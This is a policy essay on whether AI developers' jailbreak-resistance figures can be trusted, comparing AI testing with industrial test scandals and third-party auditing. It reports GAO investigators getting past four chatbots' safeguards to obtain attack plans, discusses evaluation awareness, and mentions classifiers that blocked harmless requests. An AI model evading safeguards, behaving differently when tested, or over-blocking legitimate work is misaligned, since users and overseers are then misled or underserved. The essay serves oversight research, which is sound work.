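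The formula for the judge's score also limits how large a gap the judge could have caused. If two systems are equally safe, their expected scores can't differ by more than the difference in t or the difference in f, whichever is larger. In the example with scores of 46% and 60%, t and f each differ by 14 points, and so do the scores. For a judge to produce a 52-point gap between two equally safe models, one of its error rates would have to differ by at least 52 points between them, which would be obvious to anyone who read a few dozen answers.

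However, the attacks must not favour one of the models. OpenAI's fixed list of prompts favours Astra because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models. Gray Swan, which ran the fixed prompt injection test for Anthropic, reduced this problem by choosing attacks that had worked on several models.

Repeating the same test procedure can also show that a model has got worse. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI noticed regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and adjusted what the models refuse in response. A developer can use the figure this way without an outside comparison, even if it doesn't measure resistance to real attackers.

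The other useful thing to measure is the effort an attack takes. Amy Chang of Cisco has said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user (The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). If that is right, the practical question is how much persistence is needed, which attack potential scores for security products are meant to measure.

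But a single measurement of effort is very imprecise. Suppose that every hour of work has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, and that one team succeeds after 10 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the average time similar teams would take runs from about 3 hours to about 400. If ten teams work separately and take 10 hours on average, the interval narrows to between 6 and 21 hours. UK AISI was therefore right to warn against comparing the hours it spent on Fable 5 with its work on other models, even if its methods had not changed.

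These problems weaken the case for relying on published figures more than they weaken any other position. A reader of a system card can seldom tell whether a low attack success rate reflects strong safeguards, old attacks or a lenient judge. A law against false statements doesn't help if the reported rate is accurate. A developer's comparison of its own models under the same adaptive procedure is still useful.

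Auditing works better because records of the tasks, the number of tries, the judge's verdicts and the exact configuration would reveal most of these errors and allow an auditor to recalculate the rate. But records of fixed attacks can't show how the system would perform against attackers who adapt, so an auditor who finds only fixed attacks should ask for new, adaptive tests.

Supporters of independent testing can point to the human participants who broke every scenario when a program broke 69% of them. A laboratory that brings in many attackers with different ideas resembles the public more closely than a developer's program does. But the same 3/n bound applies when all of the laboratory's attacks fail, and 2,000 failed attempts by a government team rule out no more than the same number by the developer's own staff would, if their skill and access are equal.

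People who would disregard jailbreak figures are right that clean results can't show a dangerous ability will stay inaccessible, but their case is weaker when the results are bad. If an adaptive program gets a model to complete most of a list of seriously harmful tasks, real attackers can probably do the same, and an authority could refuse the release without knowing the exact rate.

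## Does the developer's interest distort the results?

A jailbreak figure can be wrong even when everyone involved wants an honest answer, but the company that runs the test usually wants the model to pass, because it earns nothing from a model it can't release. It also makes most of the choices that determine the result. Regulators in other industries have relied on manufacturers' tests for decades, and scandals in those industries show several ways this conflict of interest can distort results. Staff have invented data, products have performed better during tests than in normal use, engineers have altered tests to pass them on time, and companies have chosen and described tests in ways that misled buyers. A check that catches one of these problems often misses the others.

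### Invented data

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States and did more than a third of the country's private toxicology work. Chemical companies paid it to feed their products to rats, often for two years, and passed its reports to the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as evidence of safety.

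A laboratory assistant later testified that nobody had recorded the rats' weights for parts of a study for Monsanto, and that he had watched the head of the toxicology section make up figures to fill the gaps. Staff also replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. The section head had come from Monsanto and later returned.

In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies and began to examine the others. A federal court convicted three former officials in 1983. By then the EPA had registered some pesticides based on falsified data, and many of these products needed lengthy retesting, as EPA (1983) acknowledged. The case led to the FDA's rules on good laboratory practice, and the EPA adopted similar ones in November 1983. A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. GAO's *Pesticide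 Safety* (2014) still called for improvements in how the EPA inspects laboratories.

The rules make results harder to fabricate mainly by requiring a laboratory to keep its raw data, so anyone who invents an average must also forge the data behind it. This requirement protects less well against fake jailbreak tests, because a language model could write thousands of fake transcripts in an afternoon. Records held by someone other than the developer would be better evidence. For example, Gray Swan hosted the bounties for Fable 5 on its own platform and presumably has its own logs of the attempts.

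### A product that recognises the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software switched the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains that the software used clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. Steering is a clue because nobody turns the steering wheel during a laboratory test, when the car's wheels run on rollers.

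The laboratory results were real measurements, and repeating the same test would have confirmed them. Thompson, Carder and colleagues found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third mostly met it. Yet the two worst cars passed the official test in the California regulator's laboratory. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, but their results led the regulators to investigate, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

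That month the EPA announced that it would also screen for such software in its routine checks. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. In Europe, manufacturers must now declare how their emissions controls behave in different conditions, and interested third parties may run their own tests, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The European Commission's own research centre had pointed out the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, four years before the scandal.

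With AI, evaluation awareness could produce a similar gap without anyone intending it. The developer's interest would still matter, because a company has little commercial reason to look for a flaw that improves its results.

### Tests altered under deadline pressure

In April 2023, Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests. A whistleblower had alerted the company to the problem, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that an outside committee then found 174 more irregularities across 25 categories of test, and that 64 models were involved in all. In some airbag tests, the car had a different control unit from the cars on sale.

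The oldest irregularity dated from 1989, but irregularities became more common from 2014. The committee blamed "tight and rigid development schedules", according to Fortune (2023). Its chairman said employees were under intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt, so that the company would destroy fewer cars (AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*).

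Most of the cars seem to have been safe enough. Daihatsu rechecked them, and an outside technical firm confirmed its results. According to Toyota, the recheck found only one possible breach of a standard, which concerned whether the doors of one car unlock after a side collision. So the engineers seem to have falsified tests mainly to save time and money, without knowing of any danger to hide. But the authority had approved the cars without valid evidence, and the only way to find out whether they were safe was to test them again.

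Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of three versions of one vehicle and ordered Daihatsu to prevent a recurrence, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The ministry later proposed examining manufacturers' internal controls when they apply for approval, testing mass-produced cars afterwards, and temporarily monitoring past offenders more closely. TÜV Rheinland's *Japan* gives April 2025 and April 2026 as the planned starting dates.

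AI developers also work to launch deadlines. A developer would be doing the equivalent of Daihatsu's airbag tests if it attacked a model protected by stricter classifiers than customers get, then reported the result as if it applied to the product.

### Tests chosen and described to mislead

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, said "systematic dishonesty" by the manufacturers of the building's exterior materials was a very significant reason why the tower had combustible cladding (Inside Housing). It said they had used "deliberate and sustained strategies" to manipulate the testing process and misrepresent test data (NZ Herald).

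Each of the three main companies could cite a real test. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 on a wall with fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors, but omitted the boards from its description of the wall. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, knew that the folded version used on the tower had done very badly in a fire test, but kept selling the panels with a certificate that reflected the better result of a riveted version. Kingspan relied for years on a 2005 test of insulation whose composition it had since changed.

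This evidence became public only after the fire, when the inquiry could compel the companies to hand over their emails and test records. Celotex says it began its own review immediately after the fire and promptly disclosed its findings, according to LBC. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall in England. A good result in a large fire test could no longer qualify a combustible material for those walls, so the government had in effect decided to disregard such results.

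Misdescription would be the easiest distortion to repeat with jailbreak tests, because they produce so many true results to choose from. Anthropic has published results from a stand-in for Fable 5 and from earlier classifiers than those in its product, but unlike Kingspan, it disclosed the differences in its detailed reports.

### How common distortion is

Famous scandals can't show how often manufacturers distort their results. People remember them because the misconduct was serious and proven, and a laboratory that honestly reports a failed test rarely makes the news. Checks that covered a whole industry are better evidence of how common distortion is.

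After the Daihatsu case, Japan's transport ministry ordered 85 vehicle and equipment makers to search their own records. Five of them, or 6%, admitted misconduct: Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha. The true share is probably higher, because the companies were investigating themselves. According to *Japanese Vehicle Makers Mired in Wide-Ranging Fraud Scandal*, Toyota reviewed 7,000 records and reported problems with seven models, and the ministry later found problems with seven more.

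Not all of this was an attempt to make a bad car look good. In one rear-collision test, Toyota hit the car with an 1,800-kilogram barrier instead of the prescribed 1,100 kilograms, which sounds harder to pass. *Toyota halts sales of 3 cars after submitting faulty data* (Takahashi and Singh, 2024) reports that Mazda's chief executive blamed employees' misreading of unclear manuals and denied any "malicious falsification". But Mazda had also admitted fabricating test results, which misreading a manual does not easily explain.

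Milder distortion is far more common. When authorities in several European countries retested diesel cars after the Volkswagen scandal, almost all recent models significantly exceeded nitrogen oxide limits on the road, some by a factor of more than ten. Illegal software was only one of the causes, although a European Parliament inquiry concluded that most carmakers had used it. Only the laboratory test counted for approval at the time, so manufacturers had a strong incentive to design cars for it. Carbon dioxide emissions followed the same pattern. According to the European Court of Auditors, the official emissions of new European cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, but their estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

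Banks provide the best statistical evidence, because researchers could compare estimates made with and without an incentive to understate risk. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that it can absorb losses. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital. They switched gradually, one group of loans at a time, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could compare loans for which the estimate affected how much capital the bank needed with loans for which it did not.

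The study found that banks systematically understated the risk of loans for which the estimate mattered, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. An earlier version put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so when a model predicted a 1% default rate, between 1.5% and 2% of borrowers defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew of the extra risk.

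This can happen without any banker inventing a number. A default model involves many defensible choices, and a tendency to prefer the ones that save capital is enough. Jailbreak testers have at least as many choices to make, so their figures seem likely to lean in the developer's favor even if nobody is dishonest. We can't use the study to estimate the size of that bias, because a gap among German lenders doesn't indicate how large a gap in attack success rates would be.

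### A penalty that grows with the misses

Banks also use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading, and there the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, built in a penalty for being wrong. Every day the model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days on which the actual loss was larger, over the past 250 trading days. The more misses they count, the more capital the bank must hold. These are the thresholds and multipliers that the Committee set in 1996:

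| Misses in 250 trading days | Multiplier for the capital requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

A later version of the rule keeps the thresholds but uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

A correct model misses 2.5 days a year on average and has about an 11% chance of missing five or more. A model that misses three days in 100 has about an 87% chance of doing so, so one year is enough to tell most bad models from good ones. The bank can't easily hide a miss, because the loss appears in its accounts. Loan defaults take much longer to show up and tend to cluster in recessions, which may be why banks could understate them for years.

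The same penalty would not work for the worst harms that a jailbreak could cause. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and the true chance is 1 in 50. There is still an 82% chance (0.98^10) that ten years pass without an attack, leaving the regulator with no miss to count.

Jailbreaks are frequent enough to count, although criminals who find one don't report it. A regulator could count the jailbreaks found through bounties, research and the developer's monitoring, and tighten the requirements if there were more than the developer had forecast. But if the developer did most of the searching, it could keep the count low by searching less, so someone else would have to search too.

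### What is known about AI developers

No public case seems to show that an AI developer invented a jailbreak result, but this is weak reassurance because no authority has published a check of a developer's complete test records. Daihatsu's irregularities went back 34 years by the time the committee reported them, and the investigation began only after a whistleblower came forward.

Most of the known problems are incomplete or late reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. A group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul, which Google denied. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.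 Customers were using these models while outsiders had no test results to examine, though delaying or omitting a report is not the same as misreporting results. SB 53 now forbids such delays when large developers release new frontier models.

In two other cases from 2025, the company tested a different version of its model from the one it released. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The released version solved about 10% when it was tested by Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath. OpenAI had apparently used a version with more computing power. Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, but it had entered a specially tuned version. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though LMArena said Meta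 should have made it clearer. Both results concerned ability rather than safety, but a developer could make a model's safeguards look stronger in the same way.

Few outside measurements of resistance to jailbreaks are comparable enough to a developer's own to check it. Franco's adaptive program and Anthropic's both had success rates of about 5% against Fable 5, but the similarity is a coincidence, because one is a share of attempts and the other a share of tasks. UK AISI's results don't contradict Anthropic's number either, but they do make its summary look generous. The card's opening pages conclude that breaking the safeguards for computer security is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but the card reports further down that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours.

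Developers also change their tests between models. For Fable 5, Anthropic replaced some of its prompts about targeted violence and changed how it averages results over a model's settings. It also gives scores for older models, but warns that these may differ from those in earlier cards. Readers can therefore compare models fairly within the card, but could be misled if they look for a trend across several cards.

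Corrections can be a sign of honest reporting. Two days after the launch, Anthropic published a dated list of changes to the Fable 5 card. The company had put the wrong model's name on several charts and misstated the setting at which the model did best in one test. It had also changed one safeguard, which stops people from using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, and rewrote the description to match. None of the changes affects the jailbreak results, but the safeguard change shows that a card can be partly out of date within two days of a launch.

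It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise, because the promises are vague. The 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including whether to pause development. Some companies have also weakened their commitments without explaining why, and it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic) on criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores rate the documents and not the companies' conduct, so a company with a poor score could still test carefully.

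California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges broken policies and misleading statements, but no court has ruled on it, and it doesn't concern jailbreak figures.

### The defence of developers

Developers publish results that make them look bad. The clearest example is the Fable 5 card, which includes UK AISI's findings and warnings. The developer could have left these out to hide the weakness, since no American law required it to consult the institute.

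The same card contains other unwelcome findings. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The samples were small, however, and Fable 5's rate rose to 96% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app. Anthropic also wrote that it was much less sure than it had been with earlier models that Fable 5 fell below its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, an admission that bore directly on whether the model should be on sale.

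Launch pressure can also make a product more cautious. Anthropic wrote that, to launch Fable 5 sooner, it had concentrated on making the classifiers robust and broad, and would reduce the false alarms later. As a result, customers had harmless requests blocked. Daihatsu's engineers, under similar pressure, had taken shortcuts on the safety test itself.

These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, but none of them stopped the release. A company has much less reason to withhold a bad result that still allows release than one that would keep the product off the market. Only a complete record would show whether the company had ever had a result that serious. Anthropic also had a reason to publish UK AISI's findings first, because UK AISI could have described them itself.

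Reputation and liability also restrain developers, but only if they expect cheating to be discovered. AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which would have good reason to leave a supplier that faked its safety tests. Volkswagen also had a reputation to lose, and Daihatsu's whole business depended on government approval, yet both cheated on regulatory tests.

Some distortions of jailbreak figures are easier to detect than others. Anyone with an account can attack a released model, so a company that claimed near-perfect safeguards would quickly look foolish or dishonest if strangers broke them on the first day. Hardly anyone outside the company can discover that it ran five test campaigns and published the best one, or that it chose the more lenient of two judges. Developers therefore probably seldom invent figures but often select favourable ones. An authority that receives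 a developer's figure can usually assume that somebody measured it, and should spend most of its effort finding out what else the company measured.

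## Do outside testers do better?

Developers can choose which results to publish, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing. But an outside tester may also hesitate to report bad news, because it usually needs something from the developer, such as the contract, access to the model or permission to publish. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors.

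### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their smoke and waste water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

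Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a reformed system for two years:

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
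| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of them, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The last row compares the auditors' readings with those that engineering colleges took at the same plants, usually within a few weeks. The gap was especially large for particles in boiler smoke. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. The average fee was well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors probably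 never took all the measurements.

Under the reform, the plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, or cut off its power, but it took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the plants expected a penalty.

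### Why the auditors became more truthful

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on the terms of the job, and the reform did not succeed merely by attracting better firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group compared with the other group. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they suspected re-checks could happen there too.

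Each change probably also depended on the others to work. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the re-checks. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old fees, they would still have lost money by doing the work properly. If fees had risen without re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

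The study covered one state over two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Still, the regulator adopted part of the reform in 2015, when it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the new scheme cites the study's findings.

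An AI developer that picks and pays its own outside tester is using Gujarat's old system, as is a manufacturer that hires a laboratory under the Common Criteria. The new system would be fairly easy to copy. Developers would pay a fee for each model into a common fund, and an authority would assign the laboratory. Because a laboratory needs time to learn a developer's systems, the assignment should probably last longer than one model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

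### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

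The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that, in a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had found the result catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

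The House committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised employees. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had a formal duty to the regulator, and the expertise and access that outside testers usually lack, but Boeing still decided their pay and promotion.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and provide advisers for them to consult. Before it delegates approval of a critical system, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

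The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, but with more checks. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors issue them in alternate weeks, so the agency can compare the problems each group finds.

### Breast implants and device laboratories

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

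TÜV Rheinland inspected the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined the business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits or test the devices, unless it had evidence of a problem. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that it had been negligent.

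EU rules now require notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. Unannounced attacks through ordinary customer accounts would serve the same purpose for AI.

In the United States, makers of medical devices often hire outside laboratories to test whether their products are safe for the body. In February 2024 the FDA warned the industry that a growing number of submissions contained unreliable data from these laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some results had been copied from other companies' submissions. Later that year the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute of Soochow University. In 2025 it told both that it would reject all their study data until they corrected the problems. Manufacturers that had hired them in good faith had to find other evidence.

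A manufacturer sees only its own laboratory's report, so it would have had little chance of noticing the copied results. The FDA could notice them because it receives files from many companies. Similarly, an authority that collected transcripts of jailbreak tests from every developer could discover that a laboratory had charged several of them for the same outdated list of attacks.

### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

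The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, avoided most of these conflicts of interest by testing AI products without telling the developers. In spring 2026, its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid (MeriTalk, 2026).

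Safeguards were triggered in all four chatbots, for instance refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, according to GAO. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

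GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the chatbots. Still, if the four tests count as independent, four successes out of four rule out a success rate below about 47% for similar investigators, with 95% confidence (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). That estimate is very imprecise, but it is enough to support the main finding that these safeguards did not reliably stop a determined user.

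A more serious weakness is that GAO did not compare the chatbots with ordinary web search. Anthropic objected that without this comparison, GAO had not measured uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It did not test how long the same people would have needed with a search engine, and it told the companies that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

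Outside testers can also have reasons to prefer an alarming result. Senator Hassan, who requested the tests, used the results to call for legislation the day they came out. GAO reaches its findings independently of her, but a comparison with web search would have made those findings harder to dismiss.

### OpenAI's answer to GAO

According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI responded by running the requests behind 325 earlier responses through the newer GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI thought three of the earlier responses had fallen short of its policies, and said Astra refused the requests behind those three.

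The developer reported this result, and GAO did not verify it. The replay also used fixed requests written for an older model, while the investigators could respond to refusals. The result is good evidence that the same requests would now work less well, but weak evidence that the same investigators would fail.

The result here also depends on whether one counts individual responses or completed plans. If the three bad responses were among the 325, they made up less than 1% of the total, but GAO needed only a few useful answers to complete its plan. FedScoop reports that an unnamed company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had led to refusals and another third to harmless answers, while the rest had been redirected towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

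All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). That is a fair point, but developers can make it about any outside test that takes half a year to publish. GAO could have addressed it by rerunning the tests on the current products shortly before publication.

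Working in secret also had drawbacks. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A tester with access to the developer's logs could have found out. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it treats paid American accounts like the ones GAO used as lower-risk than free or foreign ones, so the results may not apply to other users. Without details of the attack, a developer may also not know what to fix. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the attack and strengthen its safeguards.

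### Access and time for AI evaluators

Most outside evaluators work with the developer's permission, which gets them earlier and deeper access than GAO had, but the developer decides how deep that access goes. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send requests to a model and read its answers can't do a rigorous audit. Access to the model's internal workings allows stronger attacks and helps explain why an attack failed. Documents about how the developer trained and tested the model can also help the auditor find likely weaknesses.

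Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission can lose even their ordinary user accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions. The companies' terms of use often forbade the kind of testing that finds jailbreaks. GAO did such testing anyway, and one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. The risk of suspension might make academics more cautious if their research depends on their accounts.

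Testing time is also disputed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

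Automation can replace some of this time, but people still need time to develop new attacks. Suppose a team needs 10 working days on average to find a jailbreak and has the same chance of success each day. It has about a 26% chance of finding one in 3 days (1 − e^−0.3) and an 86% chance in 20 days (1 − e^−2). If the developer allows only 3 days, even an excellent and completely independent team will usually find nothing. UK AISI made progress on an attack against Fable 5 but ran out of time to finish it.

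### Pay and freedom to publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to avoid depending on developers for money. In 2025 it said that it did not take payment from them for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and access to one model gives it no right to see the next.

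When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it got more information than usual, including some of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's written answers about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said no other report on its website had been subject to it.

Some developer review of an evaluator's report is reasonable, since the report could reveal trade secrets or a working jailbreak. The developer should be able to ask for such details to be removed, but not to veto the conclusion. If an evaluator can publish only with the developer's approval, readers can't tell how many unfavourable reports went unpublished. An agreement could limit the review to specific kinds of secrets, set a deadline for it and let the evaluator say publicly that the developer had something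 removed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good access depends on the developer's employees to explain the system and point out its weaknesses. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do this.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages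 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company may have good reasons to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If people at OpenAI believe they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome conversation with an evaluator, they will probably say less. The evaluator may then test the wrong thing and not learn that someone at the company knew it was wrong.

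SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator such as METR. A developer and its evaluator could fill part of this gap by agreeing in advance which employees may answer questions, what information they may share, and who decides unclear cases. A law that required outside testing could protect any employee who kept to those terms.

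### What matters more than the tester's status

The auditors in Gujarat, PIP's certifier and the Chinese device laboratories were all formally separate from the companies whose products they checked, yet many of their reports were worthless. GAO had much poorer access, but its tests revealed a real weakness. The developers could not choose GAO, stop it or edit its report. An authority should therefore care more about whether testers would lose future work, access or their careers for honestly reporting a bad result than about whether they are a government body, a private firm or a team inside the company.

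The authority should care nearly as much about whether someone repeats part of the work. Repeat tests are harder to interpret for jailbreaks than for smoke, because a team that misses a jailbreak may have been careless or may have done good work and been unlucky. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that would help. Whoever hires an inspector sometimes secretly changes what there is to find, then checks whether the inspector reports it. An authority could have the developer weaken one safeguard in some of the versions that a laboratory receives. If competent testers find such a weakness 80% of the time, they would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2^3), so a laboratory that missed all three would need to explain why.

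A tester needs skill as well as enough time and access to the actual product. A government laboratory can lack these as easily as a private one. CAISI has a small budget and reported ties to the White House, so its official status alone is not enough reason to trust its results.

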